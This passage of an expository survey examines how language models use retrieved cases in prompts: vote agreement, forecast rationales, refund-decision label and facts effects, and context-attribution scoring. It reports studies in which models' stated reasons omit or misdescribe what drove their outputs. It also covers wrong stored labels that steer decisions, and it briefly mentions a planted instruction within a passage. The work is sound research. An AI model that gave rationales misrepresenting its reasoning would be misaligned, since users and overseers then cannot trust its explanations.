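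If the match scores are the boiler cases' similarities of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, case B gets a weight of 0.39, C gets 0.33 and A gets 0.27, so all three affect the outcome. If the model multiplies the scores by ten, the weights become 0.81, 0.16 and 0.02, and case B almost decides the outcome alone. So attention can easily pick out the nearest case, but giving exactly the three nearest cases one equal vote each is harder.

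Wu and Cao (2026) proved a version of this in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, for a simplified model with a single attention layer and two possible labels. For any odd number of voters from three upwards, with at least two more cases than voters, some set of cases makes the model's direct answer differ from the vote. Real language models have many layers, so the result does not rule out a direct vote in practice. The same simplified model can compute the vote if it produces intermediate steps. At each step it selects the nearest case it has not yet used, adds the label to a running total and marks the case as used. These steps are lists of numbers, not sentences, but they are a clear example of intermediate steps that carry out the computation instead of describing it afterwards.

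In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared language models with two simpler classifiers. For each target, they retrieved the 1, 10, 20 or 30 most similar training examples and put them in the prompts of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. They gave the same examples to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which returned the most common label, and to a logistic regression trained only on those examples.

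They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of targets that get the same label from both methods and p_e is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini with ten examples. For 50 targets per dataset, one of the researchers also judged how many of the examples were relevant.

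| Dataset and task | Relevant examples | Accuracy of vote | Accuracy of GPT-4o-mini | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News: topic | 79% | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Implicit Prompts: offensive or not | 76% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| News Category: topic | 66% | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| SST-2: positive or negative | 60% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| AuTexTification: human or machine text | 31% | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
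| SemEval-2019: attitude in social media posts | 21% | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

On the two news datasets, GPT-4o-mini behaved much like a vote. On AuTexTification, it had almost the same accuracy as the vote but hardly agreed with it beyond chance, so the two were right about different texts. On Implicit Prompts, the model and the vote gave the same label about 93% of the time, but κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.33 because both chose "offensive" for nearly everything.

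Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that language models act like these classifiers when the examples are relevant and otherwise rely on knowledge in their weights. They report a correlation of 0.73 between relevance and agreement for GPT-4o-mini with ten examples, and 0.80 with twenty. Each correlation is based on only six datasets, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. They acknowledge that they have not shown that relevance causes the agreement.

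Agreement with the vote also calls for caution because two accurate classifiers will often give the same correct label, whatever methods they use. On AG News, GPT-4o-mini might recognise a sports story without the examples. Targets whose examples have mixed labels are a better test, since the vote is less obvious. GPT-4o-mini matched the vote on 82% of these targets for AG News, 76% for News Category and 48% for SemEval-2019.

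Sometimes a model predicted a different label from the one all its examples shared. Qwen did this often on Implicit Prompts. For about 16% of the targets, all ten examples had the same label, but Qwen gave that label for only 36% of those targets. When it gave a different label, a reader who saw the ten examples beside the prediction would have a self-refuting explanation of the kind that Dodge describes.

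Narnoli and Surdeanu tested the fallback by giving the models ten poor examples and comparing their answers with those they gave without any. GPT-4o-mini's two sets of answers agreed closely, with a κ of 0.86 on AG News and 0.98 on News Category, so the poor examples changed few of them. But κ exceeds 0.6 in only 7 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, although Narnoli and Surdeanu describe agreement as substantial in the vast majority of comparisons. On AuTexTification it was 0.09 for Llama and 0.05 for Qwen, so the poor examples evidently changed many of those answers.

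They also found that the models agreed with the vote only very slightly more than with logistic regression. For GPT-4o-mini with ten examples, the average κ over the 50-target samples is 0.49 for the vote and 0.48 for the regression. The regression used word frequencies and had few examples to learn from, so a better classifier of that type might have agreed more closely with the models.

TimeCAP's results are consistent with this, since GPT-4 outscored a vote over its retrieved cases in all three domains. A language model with cases in its prompt sometimes reaches the same answer as a vote, but a reader can't assume that it will for a particular target. Where the two nearly always agree, Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest replacing the language model with the vote. The displayed cases would then determine the prediction, and accuracy on AG News would fall by about one percentage point.

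### A forecast with a stated calculation

A language model may also describe how it used the cases. If the description is precise enough, someone else can follow it and compare the results with the model's predictions. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) applies this check to GPT-4. The model infers a rule from labelled objects, states the rule and classifies new objects. The researchers then test whether the stated rule would give the same classifications.

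In *Exploring LLM Features in Predictive Process Monitoring for Small-Scale Event-Logs*, Padella, de Leoni and Dumas (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict from past cases how long business processes would take. One dataset contains loan applications to a Dutch bank. Each past case lists the amount requested, the steps that staff completed and when they completed each one, and its outcome is the total duration. The prompt contains 100 past cases chosen at random, so the model has to find the similar ones itself.

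The target was an application for €18,000 that had been running for 8,571 minutes, or almost six days. In its rationale, the model wrote that it selected past loans of €10,000 to €25,000 and listed their 20 durations in order. It removed the longest, 71,762 minutes, as an outlier and took the median of the other 19. This gave 9,713 minutes, which was also its forecast.

The arithmetic is correct. The tenth and eleventh durations are both 9,713, so the median would be the same with the outlier included. Someone with the original 100 cases could also check whether the model had copied the durations correctly and found every loan in that range.

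But a correct calculation can still be a poor way to forecast. Nine of the 19 loans took less than 8,571 minutes, and the target had already passed that point. Among the ten that took longer, the median is about 17,200 minutes, or 12 days. The model's method does not use this information, and its forecast leaves the bank only 19 more hours to finish. A reader can find this problem by comparing the method with the target's facts, but not by recomputing the median.

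### What a match can establish

A smaller, invented example shows how much a match can prove. A bank wants to forecast how long a €12,000 loan application will take, and the prompt contains seven past loans.

| Amount | Duration |
|---|---|
| €4,000 | 6 days |
| €9,000 | 9 days |
| €11,000 | 14 days |
| €12,500 | 10 days |
| €14,000 | 21 days |
| €15,000 | 12 days |
| €30,000 | 40 days |

According to its explanation, the model took the median duration of the five loans between €8,000 and €16,000. Their durations are 9, 10, 12, 14 and 21 days, so the median is 12 days.

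Suppose the model forecasts 12 days. The forecast matches the result of the stated method, and the bank has a calculation it can defend to a customer. The match does not show that the model filtered the loans by amount, because the median of all seven durations is also 12. The model might also have reached 12 some other way and then found a calculation to support it.

Suppose the model gives the same rationale but forecasts 16 days. The stated method does not give 16 when carried out correctly, so the model may have made an arithmetic mistake or used a different method. The mean of all seven durations is 16, so the model may have averaged them all, but the match does not prove that it did. In either case, the bank should not present the rationale as the reason for the forecast.

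A better test is to change a case so that the competing methods give different answers. If the duration of the €4,000 loan changes from 6 to 20 days, the median of the five selected loans stays at 12, but the median of all seven rises to 14. A model that follows its stated method should still forecast 12. Repeating this with many altered cases would make a match by chance less likely. The same test can be run on the Dutch loans, where removing the 21,550-minute loan lowers the stated median to 8,907.5, while removing the 4,771-minute loan leaves it at 9,713.

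Padella and colleagues' prompt asks for the reasoning before the answer, so Gemini could have taken its forecast from the calculation it had just written. In that case the written median did contribute to the prediction, even if other factors determined which range of loan amounts the model used. But they used the "thinking" version of Gemini, which works through a problem before writing the visible reply, so it may have arrived at a number before it wrote the rationale.

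### Running the strategies that the model described

Padella and colleagues also examined the stated methods on a larger scale. They read 50 rationales for each of three processes: the loans, closures of bank accounts, and visits to a hospital emergency department. They identified 12 strategies for forecasting duration, such as finding cases with similar attributes or steps and then taking the mean, median or most common duration. They programmed each strategy and ran it on the same test data.

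The model's forecasts were more accurate than those of every programmed strategy. With 100 past loans, its average error was 6,508 minutes, against 8,614 for the best programmed strategy. Taking the median of cases with similar attributes, the strategy closest to the €18,000 example, gave an average error of 8,957 minutes.

For each strategy, they then compared the model's error with the programmed version's on only the forecasts for which the model had described that strategy. If the model had done exactly what the program did, the errors would have been identical. For loans, the errors differed by 6% to 75%, depending on the strategy. The difference was 51% for the median of cases with similar attributes, but only two of the 50 rationales described that strategy.

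Padella and colleagues conclude that the model performs "higher-order reasoning" rather than merely copying known methods. The model was more accurate than the programs, but its rationales could be incomplete or wrong about how it reached its forecasts. The programs may also have been too rigid, because a program needs a fixed definition of "similar", while the model may choose a different range of amounts for each target. Comparing average errors can't separate these explanations. That would require recomputing each forecast from the range and cases given in its rationale, then checking whether the result matches the model's forecast.

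Another of their experiments gives some evidence that the stated strategies are incomplete. Padella and colleagues replaced the names of steps and attributes with four-character codes, using the same code for the same name throughout. The average error on the loans rose from 6,508 to 9,246 minutes. A program that selects loans by amount and takes a median would give the same answer under either set of names, provided the amounts stay readable. The model's forecasts therefore seem to depend on what the names mean, which it learned in training and which the calculation for the €18,000 loan doesn't use.

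The codes may also have confused the model in other ways. On the hospital data, its error rose from 115 to 2,077 minutes, far above the error of the worst programmed strategy. Renaming could have made the model choose a worse method or carry out the same one badly, so the experiment does not prove that any particular rationale was false.

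## Refund and warranty decisions made next to past cases

Padella and colleagues renamed the steps and attributes in every past case at once, so they could not tell what information their model had used from any of them. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested the effects of a past case's facts and its decision separately. They asked language models to approve or deny refund, warranty and insurance requests shown next to three past cases. In some runs they kept the facts of the past cases and changed the recorded decisions, and in others they left out the decisions and changed the facts. In four of seven models, the recorded decisions shifted the new decision in the same direction. The facts had the opposite effect, with models approving fewer requests next to past cases that deserved approval than next to past cases that deserved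 denial.

### Ten minutes of hot water

In one of the requests, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water runs out after about ten minutes of showering in an apartment booked for four people for five nights. The guest reported the problem with a video on the first day, and stayed. The host says that the tank is small and refills in an hour. The policy, which Yao and colleagues paraphrased from Airbnb's public one, covers advertised amenities that do not function, but excludes minor inconveniences and problems that the guest caused. It also requires a report within 72 hours.

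Ten minutes of hot water could count as a broken amenity or as an inconvenience. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six attempts when it saw no past cases.

The six past cases are copies of this request with a few details changed. Three are *deny-side* cases, whose facts call for denial under the policy: the shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guests emptied the tank by leaving the tap running for an hour, or the guest complained three weeks after checkout without evidence. The other three are *approve-side* cases, whose facts call for approval: the host cancelled the day before check-in, the apartment had no hot water in winter, or it had no running water.

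| Past cases in the prompt | Recorded decision | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 of 6 |
| Deny-side | Deny | 0 of 6 |
| Deny-side | Approve | 6 of 6 |
| Deny-side | Not shown | 6 of 6 |
| Approve-side | Not shown | 0 of 6 |

The second and third rows have the same request, policy and past-case facts, and differ only in the recorded decisions. DeepSeek denied the refund every time in the second row and approved it every time in the third, so the recorded decisions influenced this prediction.

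The last two rows show how the facts of the past case influence the judgment. Having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a real defect next to a crooked shower head, but like an inconvenience next to a winter stay with no hot water.

If the past cases had no effect and each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts would all give the same answer about 1 time in 32. In each of the four conditions with past cases, all six answers were the same. But this request is the paper's illustration, and the averages over many requests are better evidence of how large the effects usually are.

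### How the requests and cases were chosen

Yao and colleagues paraphrased nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules, Apple's warranty, an Allianz travel policy and the US tax agency's rules for waiving penalties. They wrote 310 requests under these policies with the help of an AI assistant. DeepSeek decided each request four times without past cases. The 65 requests it approved one, two or three times became the targets.

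Four decisions are only a rough way to find requests that DeepSeek approves about half the time. When DeepSeek decided each of the 65 targets 34 more times, its approval rate was between 25% and 75% for only 24 of them. The recorded decisions mattered about as much for the other 41 targets, so the main result does not depend on requests that are almost exactly even.

Choosing close calls still makes the effects of past cases easier to find, because past cases are unlikely to change a decision the model would always make. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) found a similar pattern when 12 models judged code, online comments and meals after earlier verdicts in the same conversation. A history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts moved the next verdict by about five percentage points on average, and the effect was roughly twice as strong on items the model was unsure about.

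An approve-side case often qualifies under a different rule from the one in dispute. A cancelled booking, for example, doesn't help decide how much hot water is enough. Yao and colleagues therefore also wrote *same-rule* cases, which change only the details that make the target case borderline.

Three people who did not know the intended answers judged 70 of the original past cases from the policy alone, and their consensus matched the intended decision every time. They also judged 40 of the targets, and for 35 of these the policy did not directly settle the answer. The experiment can therefore show that past cases changed a decision, but usually not that they made it wrong.

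### The label effect and the facts contrast

The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the targets when they appeared next to the original past cases. Each percentage comes from 390 decisions, six for each target. Without past cases, the approval rate was 51.5%.

| Recorded decision on all three cases | Approve-side facts | Deny-side facts |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| Not shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
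| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

The *label effect*, L, is the change in the approval rate when the same three cases carry approvals instead of denials. It is the average of the change in the two columns:

L = ½ [(40.0 − 6.4) + (76.7 − 32.1)] = ½ (33.6 + 44.6) = 39.1 points

The *facts contrast*, F, is the change when approve-side cases replace deny-side cases and neither group shows its decisions:

F = 34.6 − 58.5 ≈ −24 points

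A positive L means the target's decision follows the recorded decisions. A negative F means cases deserving approval lead to fewer approvals than cases deserving denial. The 95% intervals are 28.7 to 49.0 for L and −37.0 to −12.5 for F, and each effect had the same sign in all nine policies.

Recorded denials changed the approval rate more than recorded approvals did. Compared with showing no decisions, denials lowered the rate by 28 points on approve-side cases and 26 on deny-side cases, while approvals raised it by 5 and 18. Similarly, Temkit found that a history of "no" verdicts shifted later verdicts about one and a half times as much as a history of "yes" verdicts.

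The two effects can also cancel out. In a well-kept archive, approve-side cases were approved and deny-side cases were denied. DeepSeek approved 40.0% of the targets next to correctly approved cases and 32.1% next to correctly denied ones, a difference of only 8 points. An operator who compared just these two conditions might conclude that past cases hardly matter, even though both effects were large.

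### Results for seven models

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the small, middle and large versions of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. The table gives both measures in percentage points, and an asterisk means that the 95% interval excludes zero.

| Model | L, original cases | L, same-rule cases | F, original cases | F, same-rule cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1* | +51.9* | −23.8* | −12.1 |
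| Claude Haiku 5.5 (small) | +28.2* | +31.3* | −22.1* | −13.3* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | +11.0* | +23.1* | −27.2* | −31.3* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (large) | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0* | −40.5* |
| GPT-6 Luna (small) | +23.3* | +36.4* | −19.5* | −30.3* |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (middle) | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8* | −25.1* |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (large) | −3.1 | −7.9* | −27.2* | −41.0* |

The small models followed the recorded decisions. Opus, Terra and Sol showed no detectable tendency to follow them, and with same-rule cases Sol moved slightly away from them. The facts of the past cases affected the decisions of all six Claude and GPT models, and with same-rule cases this effect was greatest in the two largest models. A model that does not follow a wrong recorded decision may therefore still depend heavily on which cases the retriever picks.

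The labels may also have affected individual targets even when the average effect is near zero. With same-rule cases, Opus approved 11 targets more often and 20 less often when the past cases were labeled as approvals instead of denials. Some of these shifts may be chance, because the Claude and GPT models decided each target only three times per condition. Others may be real effects in opposite directions, which would cancel out when averaged in L.

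The targets were also close calls for DeepSeek, but not necessarily for the other models. In an earlier version of the paper, only 14 of the 65 targets were close calls for GPT-5.6 Luna, a predecessor of GPT-6 Luna. The table is therefore a poor basis for ranking models by how easily past cases change their decisions. A fairer ranking would use close calls chosen separately for each model.

### Earlier experiments on labels in prompts

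Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether the labels on in-context examples matter. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) first reported the result that Liu replicated. When they gave the examples random labels, performance across 26 datasets usually fell by no more than 5 points. They attributed the small drop to the examples still showing the possible answers, the kind of text to expect and the format.

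Random labels are a weak test of influence, though, because with two possible labels about half of them are still correct, so the examples give mixed evidence. Flipping every label gives consistent evidence for the wrong answer. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipped labels usually reduce performance significantly. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, eight flipped examples cut the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 79.3% to 52.8%.

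*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that larger models were more likely to follow flipped labels in the examples they were given. When all the labels were flipped, the accuracy of one large OpenAI model fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly gave the flipped answers. Small models largely kept to the ordinary meaning of the labels.

Yao and colleagues found the reverse, with the largest models following wrong labels least. The difference probably lies in the prompts. In the 2023 experiments, the examples were the main evidence that the labels had taken on a new meaning. In the refund experiment, the prompt includes an instruction to apply a written policy that defines the right decision, so a model that follows instructions well has a reason to disregard a record that contradicts the policy. The 2023 paper also found that training models to follow instructions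 made them less likely to adopt flipped labels. Neither paper tested this explanation.

How similar the examples are to the target also matters. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) put an exact copy of the target among the examples. Two models, of 6 and 20 billion parameters, gave the copy's label in over 90% of predictions when that label was correct and in over 70% when it was wrong. Lyu and colleagues call this the *copying effect*. The refund experiment used near-copies, so its label effects are probably larger than they would be with looser matches.

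In the main refund experiment, all three cases always have the same decision. In Liu's experiments, small models failed when every example had the same label. One example with the other label could restore the right answer if it came last in the prompt, but had no effect if it came first. A single case with a different decision might likewise weaken the influence of the other two.

### Why cases that deserve approval lead to denials

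Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the facts contrast. In *discriminative inference*, the model uses the approve-side cases to identify what the target lacks. The other guests had no hot water at all, while this guest had some, and the model treats that difference as a reason to deny. In a *contrast bias*, strong cases lead the model to apply a stricter standard to the next case, even if they provide no relevant information about it.

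Discriminative inference can be a sensible way to read past cases, as when lawyers distinguish a precedent. But if it only corrected mistakes, it should lower approval mainly for requests that people would deny. In the earlier version of the paper, F was −24.6 points for the 19 targets that the human judges approved and −23.3 points for the 20 that they denied. The approve-side cases therefore moved DeepSeek away from the human answer on targets that people would approve. Both explanations allow for this, since a model may give weight to a missing detail that the policy doesn't require.

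*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported an older parallel to the contrast bias. Four language models scored how relevant passages were to a search query, and they gave moderately relevant passages lower scores after four highly relevant passages than after four irrelevant ones. Earlier research had found the same effect in human assessors. In one model, Llama 2 70B, the effect disappeared and then slightly reversed as the lists grew longer. The study doesn't settle the question either, because a highly relevant passage also shows the model what a weaker one is missing.

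To separate the explanations, Yao and colleagues would need approve-side cases that qualify under a rule unrelated to what the target lacks. Such cases should not push the decision if the model is making a discriminative inference, but they should if it has a contrast bias. The earlier version comes close to this test by borrowing past cases written for another request under the same policy, and it still produced a facts contrast of −22.3 points. But for 52 of the 65 targets, every borrowed approve-side case relied on a rule that the target's own approve-side cases also used. Only four targets had borrowed cases with no such overlap, too few to decide between the explanations.

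If the models use discriminative inference, F should be more negative with the same-rule cases than with the original cases, because the same-rule cases show exactly which missing detail matters. F was more negative in five models, most clearly in Opus, where it went from −19.0 to −40.5, but it moved towards zero in DeepSeek and Haiku. A contrast bias could also explain the change in the five models, since it could be stronger when two cases differ in a single detail and are easier to compare.

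### Warnings, borrowed cases and wrong records

Yao and colleagues tested two instructions meant to keep DeepSeek from relying on wrong records, and more than half of the label effect remained under each. In that run, the label effect was 39.0 points without either instruction. Warning the model that past decisions might have been recorded wrongly, and that decisions should follow the written criteria, reduced the effect to 21.8 points. Directly ordering it not to rely on recorded decisions reduced the effect only to 29.1 points.

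The label effect also persisted when DeepSeek reasoned before answering. On requests under six fictional policies, the effect was 37.5 points with reasoning and 55.1 without. Reasoning also lowered DeepSeek's approval rate without past cases from 54% to 25%, so the label effect may have shrunk partly because the model was stricter overall.

In the earlier version, the label effect fell from 42.7 points with a target's own near-copies to 9.0 with cases borrowed from another request, and the interval for the borrowed cases reached down to zero. The facts contrast changed far less, from −29.0 to −22.3. A recorded decision seems to matter mainly when its case closely resembles the target, as the copying effect would suggest, while the facts can matter even in looser matches. Most archives will not contain three near-copies of every new request, so the facts may matter more than the labels in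 ordinary use.

In the experiments above, the researchers chose which past cases the model saw. In another test, a keyword search picked the cases from a store, as a working system would. Flipping the stored decisions moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the flipped labels. The shift was still 15.6 points when the store held no near-copies of the target case.

The earlier version contains a more detailed test under the fictional policies, with only some of the stored decisions wrong. A change in DeepSeek's decision counted as positive if it moved toward the wrong labels and negative if it moved away from them.

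| Wrong decisions in the store | Shift towards the wrong labels |
|---|---|
| 10%, chosen at random | 8.5 points |
| 25%, chosen at random | 18.3 points |
| 50%, chosen at random | 30.1 points |
| 10%, the cases the search ranks highest | 53.3 points |

A few errors in frequently retrieved cases did more damage than errors in a random half of the store. Checking a random sample of an archive could therefore miss the records that matter most. In this test, 96 of the 102 retrieved cases were near-copies of their targets, so the shifts are probably larger than they would be in an ordinary archive.

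Yao and colleagues also had a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts and showed that decision instead of the stored one. With 25% of the labels wrong at random, the shift fell from 18.3 points to between −2.0 and 5.9, depending on the method. But the checking models also made mistakes. On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, which counts those mistakes, the reduction was 31–50%, short of their 70% goal. Even a perfect check would correct only the labels, so the facts of the retrieved cases could still influence the decision.

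### An approved case beside an approval

In DeepSeek's results, three correctly approved near-copies lowered the approval rate from 51.5% to 40.0%. When a claims system approves a request and displays three similar requests that the company also approved, a customer would naturally read them as reasons for the approval, but the model may have approved the request despite them.

When a denial is displayed with denied cases, a customer would naturally infer that the cases pushed the model towards denial, and this is correct. Three correctly denied near-copies lowered DeepSeek's approval rate to 32.1%. The same kind of display can therefore suggest the right direction of influence for one decision and the wrong direction for the other, and the customer cannot tell which from the cases.

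The problem is probably worse with the largest models. The sum of L and F is a rough estimate of the approval rate after three correctly approved cases minus the rate after three correctly denied ones. For DeepSeek, the sum is 15 points, while the measured difference is 8. With the original cases, the sum is −23 points for Opus and −30 for Sol. This suggests that, contrary to what a reader would assume, both models would approve a request less often next to approved cases than next to denied ones.

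An approved case could still help explain a denial accurately if the system presented it as a contrast. When DeepSeek denied the hot-water refund alongside the approved cases, a better explanation would have been that those guests had no hot water or no apartment, while this guest had ten minutes of hot water at a time. This would at least describe the direction of the cases' influence correctly, though a customer might reasonably object that the policy does not require a total failure.

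DeepSeek gave a one-sentence reason for each decision. Yao and colleagues print three of these for the hot-water request, and none mentions a past case or a recorded decision. When it was shown deny-side cases labelled as approvals, DeepSeek wrote that the hot water was a special amenity "that does not function". It gave much the same reason when the deny-side cases had no labels. When it was shown the approve-side cases, it called the problem a "minor inconvenience". All three reasons rely on the policy's rule about amenities, which has wording that supports either answer.

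This looks like implicit use, since the past cases changed the decision but the reasons didn't mention them. Three printed reasons are too few to show how often this happens, and Yao and colleagues did not score the rest for whether they mentioned the cases. The prompt, as printed in the earlier version, also discouraged such mentions by asking for one sentence citing the criteria behind the decision. DeepSeek might have named the cases if the prompt had asked about them, and other researchers have asked models that question directly.

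The closest the earlier version comes to a systematic check is a search for reasons that repeat details found only in the past cases. The search flagged 48 of 2,340 decisions, or about 2%. It was meant to catch DeepSeek confusing a past case with the target, so it would miss a reason that said only "similar requests were approved". The experiment also can't show which past case a complete reason should have named, because Yao and colleagues always changed all three together. They would have had to change or remove one case at a time to find out.

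## Measuring a case's contribution by removing it

Several research groups have built on the idea of removing one case at a time to score each item in a prompt. They mostly developed their methods for sentences and passages, but the same calculations work for labelled cases.

### Leave-one-out scores

Let y be the model's original prediction, x the target and C the set of cases. The *leave-one-out* score of case c_i is the drop in the log-probability of y when that case is missing:

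LOO_i = log P(y | C, x) − log P(y | C∖{c_i}, x)

Suppose a model gives "two visits" a probability of 0.90 with the three boiler cases and 0.60 without case B. Case B scores ln 0.90 − ln 0.60 ≈ 0.41. The model still predicts two visits without case B, but the case made that prediction more likely. A negative score means the prediction becomes more likely without the case. *Jevidence* (2026), which applies the method to decisions based on documents, holds the original prediction fixed so every score concerns the same outcome.

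Calling a case influential based on such a score requires a cut-off. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) counts a sentence as relevant if removing it changes the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. Case B, with a factor of 1.5, would not qualify. Researchers who grade models' reports about themselves also need a threshold, as the next section explains.

### Five cases with the same outcome

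Leave-one-out can miss cases that matter a great deal together. For example, suppose a model approves a refund if at least three of the past cases in its prompt are labelled APPROVE, and denies it otherwise. The prompt contains five cases, all labelled APPROVE, so the model approves the refund. For simplicity, this example scores an approval as 1 and a denial as 0 instead of using log-probabilities.

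Removing any one case leaves four approvals, and the model still approves the refund, so every case gets a leave-one-out score of 0. But removing three cases together makes the model deny the refund. The opposite test, which shows the model only one case at a time, also gives all five cases a score of 0, because one approval is not enough for the model to approve.

The same thing happens with ordinary text. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that asks when a television series will return. One passage gives the date, and another contains a planted instruction to output that same date. Removing either passage barely changes the answer because the other is enough to produce it, so leave-one-out could miss the planted instruction.

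*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, avoid this by testing each case alongside every possible selection of the others. For n cases, the score of case c_i is

φ_i = Σ_R [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [v(R ∪ {c_i}) − v(R)]

R runs over all subsets of the other cases, |R| is the number of cases in R, and v is the model's output, here 1 or 0. In the refund example, adding a case changes the output only when exactly two others are present. The four other cases form six such pairs. Each pair has a weight of 2! × 2! / 5! = 1/30, so every case's score is 6/30, or one fifth.

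If we add the cases to the prompt one by one in random order, the third case always turns the denial into an approval. Each of the five cases is equally likely to be third, so each scores 1/5. The scores add up to 1, which is the difference between the model's output with all the cases in the prompt and its output with none.

Shapley values do not show that the cases are redundant, though. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) similarly proves that two AI models that always give identical responses both get positive Shapley credit, although either could replace the other. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that some of the mathematical guarantees behind Shapley values can also fail when a language model samples a new output each time.

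### A line fitted to random removals

ContextCite removes many items at once. Each time, it keeps every item with a probability of one half and measures how likely the original response still is. It then fits a simple linear model, called a *surrogate*, to the results:

logit P(y | v, x) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_nv_n

Here v_i is 1 if item i was present and 0 otherwise, and logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). The weight w_i is the item's score. The fitting procedure sets many weights to zero, on the assumption that a response usually depends on only a few items. In one example, 32 random removals were enough to fit the surrogate for a text of 98 sentences.

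Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on question answering and summarisation. Removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest reduced the probability of the response more than removing those with the most similar embeddings. That is further evidence that a retriever's similarity scores are a poor substitute for measuring influence.

In the refund example, the model approves in 11 of the 16 subsets that contain a given case and in 5 of the 16 that do not. A linear surrogate fitted to the approvals and denials in all 32 subsets gives each case a weight equal to the difference, 6/16 = 0.375. It therefore predicts that removing the first case will lower the output by 0.375, but the output does not change. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside some of the removals and checking whether the surrogate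 predicts them, which would reveal the problem here.

| Method | Score of each case | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | The cases did not matter. |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | Without one case, the approval would be a fifth weaker. |
| Linear surrogate | 0.375 | Without one case, the approval would be over a third weaker. |

A customer would learn more from being told that the approval stands as long as any three of these five cases remain. Finding this out requires removing cases in groups. Swapping all the labels together, as in the refund and warranty experiments, also detects a joint effect, but it doesn't show how many cases are needed to produce it.

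### Content that the model already knows

A case can also repeat information already stored in the model's weights. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) studied this by controlling what the model knew. They used passages about cybersecurity, not labelled cases.

They fine-tuned three open models, LLaMA3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on a collection of cybersecurity texts. To check that the training had worked, they asked the models multiple-choice questions without any passages in the prompt. LLaMA3-8B's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%. For each of 1,987 questions, they then built a prompt with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts they had held back.

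Trinh and colleagues scored the passages with four methods: ContextCite, TracLLM, AttriBoT and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context into groups, scores each group by the effect of removing it or showing it alone, and keeps the highest-scoring groups. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) introduces a faster approximation of leave-one-out. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour vote over a model's internal representations of the text, without running the language model again for each removal. Strictly speaking, its scores explain that vote, just as the neighbours in a wrapper explain the wrapper and not the network it replaces.

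The table shows two of the measures. *Agreement* compares a method's rankings of the passages before and after fine-tuning, with most weight on the top ranks, and equals 1 if the rankings are identical. *Quality* is measured on the model before fine-tuning. It is high if the three top-ranked passages alone recover most of the accuracy that the full context adds, and if removing them loses most of that gain.

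| Method | Agreement, LLaMA3-8B | Agreement, Qwen3-8B | Agreement, Qwen3-32B | Quality, LLaMA3-8B | Quality, Qwen3-8B | Quality, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Two random rankings of six passages would have an average agreement of just over 0.3, so the lowest values here are barely better than chance. TracLLM usually found the most useful passages, but its rankings were among the least stable. Fine-tuning can change a model in ways other than adding knowledge, and a comparison with models fine-tuned on unrelated texts would show how much of the instability comes from those other changes.

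Trinh and colleagues regard the instability as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whether or not the model has already learned the content. But if the aim is to measure influence, the score should fall, because a model that has learned a fact may be able to answer without the passage, and removing the passage then makes less difference. After fine-tuning, the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all depend on the probability of the response, fell, while TokenShapley's hardly changed.

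A low score can mean either that the item is irrelevant or that it supports the answer with something the model already knows. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a passage correctly stating that a command works in an older version of a programming library. If the model learned this in training, the passage can score close to zero, and a system that discards low-scoring text would remove the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

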